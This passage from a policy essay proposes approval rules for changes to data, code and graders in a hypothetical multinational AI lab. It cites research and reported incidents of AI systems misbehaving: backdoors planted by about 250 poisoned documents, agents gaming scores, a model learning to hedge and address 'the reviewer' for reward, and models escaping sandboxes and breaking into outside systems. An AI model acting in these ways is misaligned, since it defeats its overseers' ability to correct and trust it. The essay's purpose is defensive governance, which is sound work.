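Rare changes are easier to assign, because a lab can be cautious with them without losing much time. If a lab makes a change three times per model and each approval takes two days, requiring prior approval adds at most six days.

A rough formula can help with borderline cases. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, c the chance that a signatory would catch it, and d the chance that the lab would otherwise discover it later. Let R be the days of work that the lab would have to repeat after discovering it, and H the harm if nobody ever does, also expressed in days. On average, prior approval saves

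c × p × (d × R + (1 − d) × H)

days per change, and it is worthwhile if this exceeds the delay it causes.

Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful, a signatory would catch half of the harmful changes, R is 30 days and H is 300 days. If the lab would later discover 90% of harmful changes by itself, prior approval saves about 41 minutes per change. If it would discover only 10%, the saving is a little over three hours. Neither saving justifies delaying the model by a day. But if an undiscovered flaw is ten times as bad, the saving in the 10% case rises to about 32 hours, and a day's delay becomes worthwhile.

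These numbers are invented, and a lab would struggle to estimate the real ones. Estimating p is especially hard because it depends on the rule itself. Moving a step to a lower tier makes tampering there more likely.

### Going ahead before approval

The ECB can let a bank use a changed model before the on-site inspection because the 98% floor on risk weights limits the harm until then. If the inspection goes badly, the supervisor can leave the floor in place or require the bank to fix the model. An over-optimistic model would do serious damage only if the bank got into trouble in the meantime, and a 2% reduction in risk weights is unlikely to make it fail.

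A lab can't impose a floor like this on a model's behaviour, because there is no safe way to let in 2% of a hidden flaw. But it can limit how far an unapproved change spreads. The lab could keep the last approved checkpoint, continue training with the change while it waits, and forbid anyone to use the new version for anything else until the signatory approves it. If the signatory refuses, the lab returns to the checkpoint and loses the computing done since then.

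Going ahead with a change before it is approved could save a lot of time. If approval takes two days and signatories refuse one change in 20, going ahead wastes an average of 0.1 days per change, compared with two days if the run stops and waits.

The arrangement works only if the provisional model stays isolated. Labs often use one model to write training data for another or to score its answers. If the provisional model does either, the unapproved change affects other work, and returning to the checkpoint no longer removes all its effects. The lab would have to trace everything the model had produced.

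Provisional permission may also become permanent. A signatory who refuses after three weeks of training throws away three weeks of expensive computing, and colleagues will remind them of that. By contrast, the floor in the ECB's procedure gives a bank a reason to want the inspection. A lab should therefore set a short limit, perhaps two or three days, after which the run stops unless the signatory has approved the change.

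Provisional permission is no use for a change whose harm is immediate and permanent, such as copying the weights out of the guarded computers. The ECB can limit a bank's benefit while a decision is pending, but a state that has a copy of the weights already has the whole benefit, and refusing permission later doesn't undo that.

### Automated sorting at Meta

Sorting changes into tiers takes time too. If a lab makes 1,300 changes a day and a person spends one minute classifying each, that is nearly 22 hours of work a day, or almost three full-time jobs, so software would have to do most of the sorting.

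Meta already uses software to sort changes to its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes the system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a diff is a proposed change). Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. Changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was dropping.

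RADAR first checks whether a person or an automated tool wrote the change, since each has its own rules. It then picks out the code that always goes to a human, which is open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts) and code that already requires extra reviews. For changes that people write, RADAR also checks the author's role and experience, and looks for forbidden phrases and protected files.

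Next comes a risk score from a machine-learning model, which predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. The cut-offs are percentiles:

| Who or what wrote the change | Default or usual cut-off |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% of changes |
| An AI tool without an established record | Safest 20% |
| An AI tool running an approved set of instructions with a good record | Safest 50% |

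People face the strictest cut-off, which makes sense because the AI tools do narrow, repetitive jobs, such as removing unused code, and must meet other conditions. Over the previous 60 days, each set of instructions must have caused no incidents, and reviewers must have rejected or reversed few of its changes. Meta also limits how many changes each set can make per day, from 10 for some to 2,000 for others. Each part of the company can set its own cut-offs, and for changes by automated tools, at least one relies on the later checks instead of the score.

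Finally, a language model reads the change. The change skips human review only if the model places every part in a safe category, such as reformatting or added documentation, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A human reviews the change if the model finds even one sign of risk, such as a possible logic error.

The outcomes resemble the kinds of approval in a joint lab. Changes that fail a check need prior approval from a human reviewer. AI-written changes that pass take effect after a delay during which a human can still reject them, which amounts to prior notification. An engineer whose change passes can put it into use at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR doesn't require that review if the change meets stricter criteria. When a tool follows completely fixed rules, Meta approves the tool once instead of reviewing each change it makes, as banks do with standard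 changes.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the changes it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This is good evidence that software can sort changes at the speed a lab would need.

It is much weaker evidence that automated review is as safe as human review. Meta chose these changes because they were low-risk. If the riskier half of all changes caused 98% of incidents, the safer half would have about a fiftieth of the riskier half's incident rate even without any review. The rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't put into use itself. Engineers may have abandoned some of those, and an abandoned change can't cause an incident.

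Adams and colleagues work at Meta, and the data are Meta's own. They acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other things changed during the rollout. They also report that Meta relaxed one cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50% without any loss of safety. However, they give only the current approval rate, about 60%, and not the earlier one, and they don't give separate incident rates for before and after. Other companies can't learn much from this about where to set a cut-off.

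### Changes chosen to look harmless

A more serious problem for a joint lab is that RADAR's score predicts accidents, and a saboteur, unlike an engineer who makes an honest mistake, can choose changes that get a low score. An insider who submits ordinary work for a few months will learn which files and kinds of edit pass, then hide the harmful change among similar edits. The score might then be worse than useless, because it would direct human attention away from the tampering.

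A change can also be risky even if it belongs to a category that is usually safe. Meta's language model counts added tests as a sign of safety, which makes sense for most software. In AI training, a test can determine which behaviour earns reward, so adding one can change what the model learns. As a precaution around its own testing system, Meta blocks sets of instructions whose names contain words such as "test", but an insider could avoid the block by choosing a different name.

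This problem doesn't require a person with bad intentions. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, in which researchers observed AI agents gaming the scoring in 13.8% of attempts. If a lab rewards its coding agents for getting changes accepted, they might learn to write changes that the classifier labels low-risk.

For risky changes, Bhati proposes collecting several independent kinds of evidence, such as tests by different authors and a trial release, instead of relying on one reviewer or one model. This should make it harder to fool every check at once. But a lab still has to decide which changes are risky enough for the extra checks, and a saboteur will try to influence that decision.

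### Fixed lists of protected steps

The simplest defence is to protect some steps regardless of their score. For example, EASA accepts most American alterations to imported used aircraft without review, but not alterations to critical components, however small. In a joint lab, software could similarly send a foreign signatory every edit to a protected file, so engineers couldn't avoid review by arguing that an edit was trivial.

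A list works only if it covers everything that can affect the protected step. If a protected program reads its settings from an unprotected file, a saboteur can edit that file. The lab would need to map these connections and update the map as the code changes. The list will therefore tend to grow, and the European bank rules show how a long list can overload the top tier.

In a joint lab, edits to the rules for sorting changes should also need prior approval, because whoever makes them could move any later change into a lower tier. The draft bank rules in EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) are looser. They would let a bank give notice of changes to its own policy for classifying model changes after making them, rather than before. This is tolerable for banks because the law still sets the main criteria.

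A list can also cover the circumstances of a change, such as who makes it. Under the aviation procedures, a design change can need technical validation if new staff carry out the noise tests, even when the method stays the same. A lab could likewise raise the tier when someone edits a part of the system they have never worked on before. That might catch someone using a stolen account or a beginner's mistake, but it would miss a malicious insider who has long worked on that part.

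### Adding up small changes

Like the bank rules, a lab's rules have to stop people from splitting a large change into smaller ones to avoid approval. For example, if edits that affect 1% or more of the training data need prior approval, an engineer might try to alter 10% through fifty edits of 0.2% each.

The lab can prevent this by keeping a running total of changes since the last approval. The fifth edit brings the total to 1%, and the signatory then examines all five together. The lab should count everyone's edits to the same part of the system together, because otherwise five colleagues could avoid review by making one edit each. This will sometimes annoy an engineer whose trivial edit is the fifth, but one review of five small edits is quicker than five reviews.

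Edits that cancel out should also count. If someone adds a batch of documents on Monday and removes it on Friday, the data look the same as before, but the model has trained on the batch for four days. Comparing only the data from before Monday and after Friday would miss this.

The opposite trick is to hide one risky edit in a bundle of safe ones. The EBA's draft requires a bank to assess simultaneous changes to the same model as a single change, even if they are of different kinds. A lab could apply the same principle by giving a bundle the tier of its riskiest part, which would give engineers a reason to submit the safe edits separately.

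An engineer could also get one version approved and run another. A bank that misses the date in its permission must apply for a new permission, and RADAR evaluates only the latest version of a change. A lab could tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact files and set its software to block any run whose files don't match.

### Who should classify

Banks classify their own changes, although they benefit from a lower tier. The EBA's draft adds a check by the bank's internal validation staff, who are separate from the model builders but work for the same bank. In a joint lab, a similar check by a colleague from the same state would protect only against carelessness.

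It would be safer for software to assign the initial tier, applying rules that all member states have approved to the files themselves instead of the engineer's description. Staff from any other state could raise a change to a higher tier, but lowering one would require the agreement of both sides. The person who proposed the change would still explain its purpose and expected effect, so that auditors could compare the explanation with what the change actually did.

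A state could stall a partner's work by needlessly moving changes to a higher tier. The lab might therefore require a reason for each move and publish how often each state makes one. It could also let signatories clear easy cases quickly. Under the aviation procedures, an importing authority can decide after reading a top-tier application that no further review is needed, which limits the delay from putting a change in too high a tier.

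### Random checks afterwards

Some harmful changes will still end up in the lowest tier, so people from other states should examine a random sample of it. Suppose they examine 5% of these changes and recognise tampering half the time. A saboteur who needs only one change has a 2.5% chance of getting caught, which is a weak deterrent. One who splits the work into 20 changes has about a 40% chance. Random checks therefore work best against splitting, and the protected list is needed to guard against a single small edit to an important file.

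The sample also shows how well the classifier works. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen changes and find none in the wrong tier, the lab can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are. At 1,300 changes a day, up to 13 could still be misplaced. This estimate assumes that the auditors can recognise a misplaced change, which is hardest when someone has disguised it.

No single state should be able to predict or control the selection. Otherwise, its staff could wait to submit a harmful change until the auditors had chosen their sample. The lab could combine random numbers from several states. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one state was honest.

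Auditors also need to finish before the lab does anything irreversible, such as exporting the weights.

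## Data edits, training code and the final data mixture

Researchers edit data, code and settings far more often than they change anything else, so a joint lab's speed depends mostly on how it treats these edits. The table applies the four tiering questions to the main kinds of edit.

| Change | Can the lab undo it? | Would it probably discover tampering? | Effect on the final model | How often | Kind of approval |
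|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit inside a throwaway experiment | Yes | Yes, by repeating the experiment | Small and indirect | Many times a day | Later notification |
| Edit to shared data or code before the main run | Yes | Often | None until the run starts | Many times a day | Later notification, then approval of the combined result |
| Rules for the experiments that choose the mixture | Yes, until the run starts | No | Large | A few times per model | Prior approval |
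| Final data mixture, with its code and settings | Only by repeating the training | Not reliably | Large | Once per training stage | Dual control |
| Unplanned change during the main run | Yes, from a checkpoint | Settings often, data less so | Large | A handful per run | Depends on whether it adds data |

### Experiments that the lab throws away

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing very short web pages from the training data improves a model. She trains one small model with those pages and one without, compares their scores, and deletes both models. The lab keeps only her conclusion, so it has almost nothing to undo, and she can report the experiment afterwards instead of waiting for sign-off.

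This works only if the experiment is separate from the main run. Nobody should use its model to write or score training data, and its software should be unable to alter files that the main run will read. The lab also needs a size limit, because otherwise a team could train a capable model and call it an experiment. Ettinger and colleagues ran small-scale data experiments with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so a limit around that size would probably leave room for most pre-training research.

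Auditors need a complete log of the code version, data, settings and scores of every run. Marin, a lab that trains its models in public, keeps a list called *Selected Experiment Reports*. It links each experiment to its discussion and results, and often adds a one-line conclusion, such as which learning-rate schedule worked best. A script updates the list and people then edit it by hand, so it suits readers better than auditors. If a researcher runs the same comparison twenty times and reports only the result she wanted, a hand-picked list won't show the other nineteen. Software should therefore write the log entry when each run starts.

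### Experiments that choose the mixture

An experiment with small models needs more care if its result decides the final data mixture. The lab deletes these models too, but it uses their scores to set the data proportions for the whole main run.

Choosing a mixture by trial and error is costly, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes, so developers try to predict good proportions from small models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3, which has three steps:

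1. Train many small models, each on different proportions of the sources or topics. For Olmo 3, each had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. The team trained about five models for each source or topic, which comes to 120 for the 24 topics in its web text.
2. For each test, fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its proportions.
3. Calculate the proportions with the best average predicted score, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

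The small models ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as models with 1 billion parameters did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). For models with only 1 million parameters, the correlation was 0.73. But the main model is much larger than 1 billion parameters, and *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, warns that small stand-ins inevitably introduce some bias. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small experiments tend to become inaccurate for harder skills such as maths and code. A disappointing mixture is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a saboteur could plausibly blame it on the small models' errors.

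Someone could also tilt the mixture without falsifying any scores, by changing the tests. When Ettinger and colleagues changed the tests to emphasise maths, coding or question answering, the method produced mixtures that favoured whichever skill they emphasised. A state that wanted the model to be weak in Polish could leave Polish out of the tests, and the calculation would then give Polish text little weight even though every number in the log would be correct. Chen and colleagues also got significantly different proportions when they varied the limit on repetition.

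A foreign signatory should therefore approve the rules for choosing the mixture before anyone sees the results. These include the tests, the size of the small models and the limit on repetition. The runs can go ahead without approval because another state can repeat them cheaply. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so each of the 30-million-parameter models would take a modern chip an hour or two. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, repeating all 120 would cost a few hundred dollars.

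The mid-training experiments cost more. The Olmo 3 team tested 25 sources of maths data in 80 short runs and kept five of the sources, then tested whole mixtures in five main rounds. A short run of 10 billion tokens would cost about $700 at the training speed the team reports for its 7-billion-parameter model. A second state might repeat ten of the 80 runs, chosen at random after the results were in.

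Researchers using this method still have to make some decisions by judgement. Ettinger and colleagues fixed the split between web text and code at 75% to 25% while optimising the mix of programming languages, and they dropped the optimised web proportions for mid-training because these brought no improvement. A lab could let its researchers make such choices as long as they record their reasons, since a signatory will examine the result before the main run.

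### One approval for thousands of edits

The lab fixes a data mixture only once per training stage, and by then the mixture contains the results of thousands of edits. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of the Olmo models repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets. For Olmo 3, the team first worked out the proportions of its web data on a stand-in dataset because its own wasn't finished. It then set the mix of programming languages, and finally added academic papers, which were ready much later. A signatory who approved every edit would have spent much of their time on work that later edits replaced.

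Before the main run starts, the signatory needs to examine only the edits that remain, because the main model hasn't trained on any that cancelled each other out.

The approval needn't take long if signatories review each source as the team finishes it. Suppose there are eight sources and each takes a day to review. If seven are reviewed while the team is still working on the eighth, approval delays training by only one day, plus the time to check the final proportions. If a source changes after that, the signatories can review that source alone. Chen and colleagues save work in a similar way by keeping the relative proportions of unaffected sources fixed and recalculating the rest. Over five updates, this took 74% fewer small training runs than full recalculation and kept 95% of the improvement.

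Training code can go through the same approval, and people can read all of it. In a team of mixed nationality, a colleague from another state could read each edit to the main run's code within a few days, without delaying the edit. Once the lab froze the code, the signatory would only have to examine the last few edits and anything earlier readers had questioned.

### The signed manifest, step by step

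The signatories need to approve exact files rather than a list of proportions, because "7% code" could describe any code. They can do this by signing a manifest that lists a digital fingerprint of every file in the training run. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

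Similar tools already exist. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has a format in which one signature covers a list of fingerprints for a model's weights, settings and datasets. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes making such a list when a model is ready for use. A joint lab would have to make one before training, in six steps:

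1. Freeze. The team copies the data, code and settings into storage that nobody can edit. This has to include the order of the data, because a finished model performs better on text from some points in its training than from others, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025).
2. Rebuild. Engineers from another state take the raw sources and run the filters and other processing themselves.
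3. Compare. Each side calculates the fingerprints on its own machines. If three files out of 50,000 differ, they need to investigate only those three.
4. Sign. Authorised people from two states each sign the whole list.
5. Launch. The cluster's software checks both signatures, recalculates the fingerprints and starts the run only if everything matches. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes a program that checks finished models in this way.
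6. Refuse. For the rest of the run, the software rejects any file that isn't on the list, apart from checkpoints that the run itself has saved.

Calculating the fingerprints is quick. At about 4.5 bytes per token, Olmo 3's pre-training mix is roughly 27 terabytes. A hundred machines that each read a gigabyte per second would process it in about five minutes.

Rebuilding takes longer, and it gives identical files only if every step produces the same output each time. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, removed about 85% with simple filters, then removed duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion. Another state could repeat this exactly if it used the same software versions and processed the documents in the same order. It probably couldn't reproduce synthetic text word for word, because models usually generate text partly at random. For K2-Horizon's synthetic text, a second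 state could only have approved the model that generated it and the instructions that model was given, then compared samples of the saved text with fresh output. A saboteur could therefore hide documents more easily in synthetic text than in filtered web text.

A joint lab would also need stricter records than some very open developers keep. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues released are reconstructions of the data the model saw, whereas a manifest has to list the exact files before the run starts. The lab would also have to protect the launch software, since anyone who can edit it can make it skip the checks.

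### What two signatures prove

If the launch software works, two valid signatures show that people from two states approved one exact set of files and that the run used nothing else, so an engineer can't get one mixture approved and train on another. If the rebuild was exact, the lab also knows that nobody slipped in documents between the raw sources and the final mixture.

The signatures don't show that the documents are harmless. If a bad document was already in a raw source, both states will calculate the same fingerprint for the file that contains it, and both signatures will be valid. This can happen without sabotage. Ettinger and colleagues found that public datasets they were using contained complete sets of questions from the tests they used to judge their models. They removed over 60,000 examples for one reading test alone. The first version of their search tool had missed another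 test's questions because of a processing fault. Comparing fingerprints would not have revealed the test questions or the fault.

The signatories also cannot read everything they sign. The final pre-training mix held about 3.9 billion documents, and a person reading one every second without a break would need more than 120 years to finish.

A manifest is also useful after someone finds a problem. A conference talk by OpenSSF (2025) describes using such records to identify models trained on a poisoned dataset. A joint lab could do this within minutes and see how far back it would have to go for a clean checkpoint.

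### How few documents it takes

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much tampered text it takes to plant a hidden flaw in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred tampered documents were not enough, but about 250 could plant a simple flaw in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The flaw made a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests could easily miss the flaw.

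For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The hypothetical lab in an earlier example required prior approval for edits to 1% or more of the data. A change of this size is about 6,000 times too small to meet that threshold, and keeping a running total of small edits wouldn't help much.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the effect of an honest mistake. When Ettinger and colleagues tried adding special formatting markers to their instruction data, the model's score on a school maths test fell from 49% to zero, mainly because the model put the markers in its answers and the software that read the answers couldn't process them correctly. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the model scored 46%. The effect was so obvious that the team noticed it in a small experiment.

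A lab should therefore base the tier on where the documents come from and whether another state can check them. A large batch of web pages that another state can re-filter may be safer than a small file that one government supplies. Size thresholds are still worth keeping to catch accidents, such as a filter that deletes half of the French text.

Examining each source separately also helps. If 250 tampered documents are among 3.9 billion and a reviewer reads 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 in 1,500. If all 250 arrive in a batch of 50,000 and the reviewer reads 500 of them at random, the chance is about 92%. The real chance would be lower, because this assumes that the reviewer would recognise a tampered document and that the saboteur hasn't spread them over many batches.

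The study has important limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the K2 flagship has almost 30 times as many. The flaws planted in its pre-training experiments were simple and mostly harmless. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, earlier research found more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant. Further training on clean data could also weaken a flaw, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether one would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests under certain conditions. The number of tampered examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, which suggests that the pattern isn't confined to flaws that produce gibberish.

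Even with these limits, an edit's size is a poor guide to its tier. If planting a serious flaw in a larger model took 100 times as many documents, they would still be a tiny fraction of the training data. Anthropic argues that attackers mainly struggle to get their text into a company's training data, so knowing how many documents they need helps them little. That argument applies to outsiders, but an engineer at a joint lab could already have that access. Anthropic also points out that defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen which documents to plant. A joint lab keeps this advantage only if it stores everything the model trained on.

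### Changes during the main run

Some developers expect to change a run after it has started. Marin planned to start training its 32-billion-parameter model, monitor it closely and make changes as evidence came in. After about 70,000 steps, the prediction error began to jump repeatedly. According to Marin's log, the team tried several remedies, such as tighter limits on how much each step could change the model, but none seemed to make much difference. The team eventually solved the problem with a different change. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the team also moved the run to an older type of chip when the newer ones became scarce, which required a small code change.

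Waiting for approval is expensive at this stage because the whole cluster may stand idle. At Ettinger and colleagues' price, the 1,024 chips they used would cost about $49,000 a day. If a team tried four remedies in a row and stopped the run for a day before each, it would lose four days and nearly $200,000. A foreign signatory couldn't say which remedy would work, since the team didn't know either, but it could check that a change did what the team claimed and added no new data.

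Changes the lab can foresee needn't cause any delay. The K2 flagship switched to an updated mixture partway through its run. A joint lab could prepare and sign a manifest for such a mixture while the model was still training on the old one. It could also approve a procedure for restarts and rollbacks once, before the run, so the engineer on duty could follow it at any hour.

For unplanned changes to code or settings, the lab could use the provisional permission described earlier, with a limit of perhaps 48 hours. If a signatory in another state refused the change or didn't answer in time, the lab would lose at most two days of training, or about $98,000 on the Olmo 3 cluster. If the signatories approved the change, the lab would sign an amended manifest recording the step at which it took effect.

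New data should wait for prior approval, even during a run. A few hundred documents might be enough to do harm, and the model can usually keep training on the approved mixture in the meantime, so the wait causes little delay. Removing data is less risky, so a team that suspects a faulty batch could drop it at once and seek approval within the same 48 hours. The signatory should check changes near the end of a run most closely, because less clean training remains to weaken a planted flaw.

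Some newer methods vary the data mixture during training, so there is no single final mixture to sign. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe one in *RegMix-D*, and it did better than a fixed mixture across 13 tests. They tried it only on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, so it may not work as well for a frontier model. In one version, software calculates the whole schedule beforehand, and the lab could add that schedule to the manifest. In the other, software adjusts the mixture in response to the model's progress. For that version, signatories could approve the software, the full list of documents and a range for each source, such as 5% to 10% for code, and the run would stop if the mixture went outside any of those ranges.

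## Reward models, graders and reinforcement learning environments

An engineer who tampers with a scoring rule can affect what the model learns from every task the rule covers, whereas tampering with training data affects only what the model learns from the altered documents. Suppose a reinforcement learning run includes 10 million attempts at tasks, and a program of only a few kilobytes scores half of them. Editing one line of that program could alter 5 million scores.

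Scoring errors can also compound. Suppose 1% of a model's answers show some habit, the grader scores those answers slightly higher, and each update to the weights raises the odds of the habit by 5%. After 100 updates the habit appears in about 57% of answers, and after 200 in more than 99%. Real growth is less regular, but the more often the model shows the habit, the more often the grader rewards it. Ordinary training text doesn't create this feedback, because it stays the same however the model behaves.

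### A reward for honesty

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a scoring rule that failed in this way. In February 2026, the company was training a model called Mythos Preview, partly with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model kept raising its score by adding more disclaimers and caveats.

To see how this could happen, suppose a grader looks for admissions of uncertainty as a sign of honesty. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra" and gets six points out of ten. In another attempt it adds that it may be mistaken and that the user should check an atlas, and gets eight. The second answer is no more honest, but the training software makes answers like it more likely. After enough updates, the model hedges about everything. (The details here are invented.)

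Mythos Preview also started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes on tasks that hadn't. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks.

A foreign signatory might well have approved the honesty reward, because rewarding honesty sounds sensible. The signatory therefore needs to read the rule and also see what a model learns from it, for instance in a short trial run.

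The text a grader can read may matter as much as its scoring rule. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a grader scores that reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders in some of OpenAI's training also had access to it by mistake. OpenAI's analysis included evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic traced its error to several misconfigurations in the software around the graders, so a rule that protected only the grader files would not have covered it.

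### Sorting the changes

A reinforcement learning environment consists of one or more tasks, the files and tools the model can use, and usually a grader. The table applies the four tiering questions to the main kinds of change. The frequencies are guesses.

| Change | Can the lab undo it? | Would it probably discover tampering? | Effect on the final model | How often | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
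| New reward model, or a change to a scoring rule or what a grader can read | Yes, from a checkpoint | Not reliably | Large | Several times per model | Dual control |
| New environment of an already approved kind | Yes, from a checkpoint | Sometimes | Usually small | Daily | Prior notification |
| Repair to a broken task | Yes | Usually | Small | Many times a day | Later notification |

Scoring rules justify dual control because a small edit can affect a large part of the run without lowering any test score. A signatory can read a scoring program, but a reward model is a file of numbers, so the signatory has to test it. One way is to have the old and new reward models pick the better answer in each of the same 10,000 pairs. If they disagree on 3% of the pairs, one person can read all 300 disagreements in a working day at 90 seconds each. Another state should choose some of the pairs and keep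 them secret, because otherwise an engineer could train the reward model to behave well on just those pairs. This test would still miss a reward model that misjudges only answers containing a rare phrase.

The main drawback of requiring sign-off is that it delays urgent corrections. Engineers often change a scoring rule because the model is already exploiting it, and if the correction waits a day for a signature, the model spends another day learning to exploit the old rule. OpenAI recommends tuning graders to penalise such exploitation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The lab could avoid the extra day of bad training by letting any engineer switch off the affected environment immediately. The rest of the run would continue while the corrected version waited for approval.

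Removing an environment can also do harm. Anthropic found that environments designed to teach good behaviour can greatly reduce cheating, so a saboteur could target them. Someone from another state should therefore confirm each removal within a day or two. Adding a safeguard should still require advance notice, although a draft banking rule lets banks add a test of their models without it, because whoever added the honesty reward presumably thought it was a safeguard too.

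Prior notification makes more sense for new environments of an approved kind, such as another thousand programming tasks that use the same sealed-off tools and a grader the signatories have already approved. Each batch is a small part of the run, and the team can prepare the next one while the model trains on the current one, so two days' notice needn't delay the run. During those two days, engineers from another state could have an AI model try to cheat on the tasks. An environment with a new grader, a new tool or a network connection wouldn't count as an approved kind and would need dual control.

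Many flawed environments together can do serious harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. All 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a few bad ones would do among thousands of good ones. But it is a good reason to keep a running total of environments added since the last signature, as with small data edits.

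Waiting for sign-off before repairing a broken task can do more harm than repairing it without sign-off. Suppose a task requires the model to correct a file that doesn't exist. The model can't succeed honestly, so any attempt that earns reward probably involves cheating. Anthropic has found that environments like this contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, so engineers should repair them immediately and report the repairs afterwards.

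An engineer could describe a more important change as a repair. For example, rewriting a test because it rejects correct answers changes what earns reward. Software should therefore accept an edit as a repair only if it does not change the grader or its tests. Otherwise, the engineer would have to remove the task and submit the new version for approval. Many broken tasks probably have faulty tests, so this rule would move a fair number of repairs into a higher tier.

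### Whether a fixed list can keep up

Reinforcement learning may use too many environments and graders for a fixed list of protected files to work. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The company had automated its review of all environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one the system flagged. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the system could check them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could remove or fix them.

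In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the teams that owned the environments to test and repair them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

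The objection is convincing against a list of individual environments, but less so against a list of kinds of environment. Since the freeze, Anthropic has required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. A joint lab's member states could sign off on such a specification, the shared grader programs and the software that connects them, much as banks authorise a standard procedure once. If the lab added 100 environments a day, automated checks flagged 10 of them and each flag took an hour to investigate, two full-time reviewers could keep up and have over a third of their time left.

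This works less well for graders that belong to a single task, such as the tests for one programming exercise. Nobody could sign thousands of those individually, so the lab would have to depend on automated checks and random samples. Anthropic admits that some flawed environments get past its checks, and that its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A joint lab could require someone from another state to agree before anyone dismisses a warning. Signatories would then spend their time on possible problems the software had already found, though a saboteur would try to avoid setting off a warning.

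Approvals for kinds of graders and environments should also expire. Anthropic has written that reducing this sort of cheating gets harder as models advance. A grader that last year's model couldn't fool may be easy for this year's model to fool, even if nobody has edited it. The lab should therefore retest the approved kinds with each new model.

### Pauses in 2026

There seem to be no published figures on how long routine approval of a grader takes at any AI company. The nearest evidence comes from several pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI.

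| Company and time | What the company held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
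| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed security incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

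Anthropic sorted its environments by risk. During the pause, it built software to detect when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed with this software. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until the software was improved. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of days for each group.

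OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each job separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI applied the strictest rules to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model it later judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. It gave safety research priority when moving work to the new, more secure systems.

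The largest planned run was on hold for longer than the two-week pause. It was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments remained on hold. OpenAI didn't say when the hold on the large run began, so we only know that it lasted at least ten days.

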